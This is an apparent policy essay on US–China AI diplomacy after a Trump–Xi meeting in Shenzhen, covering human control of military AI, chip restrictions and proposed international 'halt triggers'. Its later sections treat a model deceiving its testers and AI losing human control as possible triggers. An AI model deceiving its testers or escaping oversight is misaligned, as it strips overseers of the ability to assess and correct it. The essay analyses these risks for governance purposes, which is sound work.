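Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

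Even a strict version of this understanding would limit only how armies use AI. Both countries could honour it while training better and better models for hacking, as long as an officer approved each major attack.

Bessent made clear that the race would continue, saying "We must stay ahead" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this reasoning, American companies would have a reason to go faster if a Chinese model crossed a cyber threshold, even though a capability trigger would call for both countries to stop.

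Trump's position is less clear. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details. Frudd quotes him as saying at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

Chinese leaders have talked more about losing control. MIRI has collected their statements, including a speech in July in which Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That is close to a halt trigger, though he didn't say which moments would be critical.

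MIRI wants a halt and chose statements that make one look possible. Remler instead interprets Chinese policy as an effort to keep AI under the Communist Party's control, and complains that Beijing leaves terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad. Chinese officials may sincerely fear losing control of AI and also want to control its output. A country that is behind in AI has a reason to favour restraint by the leading country.

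The United States is trying to protect its lead without China's agreement. On 16 November, it restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Before the new rules, China was on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the restrictions work, Washington may see less need to negotiate a halt. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

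### Starting with triggers nobody wants met

Wagman would begin with catastrophes that neither government wants. A model's deceiving its testers is a good candidate for a trigger, because governments could agree to it without giving up an ability they had hoped to use.

A halt would still require states to give up more than the behaviour named in the trigger. If they stopped all frontier training because a model had deceived its testers, they would also lose the next model's skill at hacking and research. In the example, a state that continued alone would still gain a lead worth 40 points. A government would therefore have no reason to want the trigger met and a strong reason to deny that it had been. Denial would be easy because deception and power seeking are among the triggers with the least settled definitions.

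Wagman's list of shared dangers also includes AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such AI as a powerful lure for states. Two governments that both fear losing control of automated research can still disagree about a halt, because each may think that it could keep control and its rival could not.

A government would give up less by joining a halt that stopped only the developers whose models had deceived their testers. If it gave up a lead worth 10 points instead of 40, it would need to put the danger at only 1 percent to be willing to join. But other frontier training would continue, including training that might produce the same fault in a different way.

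As a more modest first step, each government could report serious failures of control through the new channel. Such reports could persuade a sceptical government that the danger was larger than it had thought. In the example, this scepticism keeps B from joining the halt. But a government that reported a failure would also reveal to its rival something about what its best models can do.
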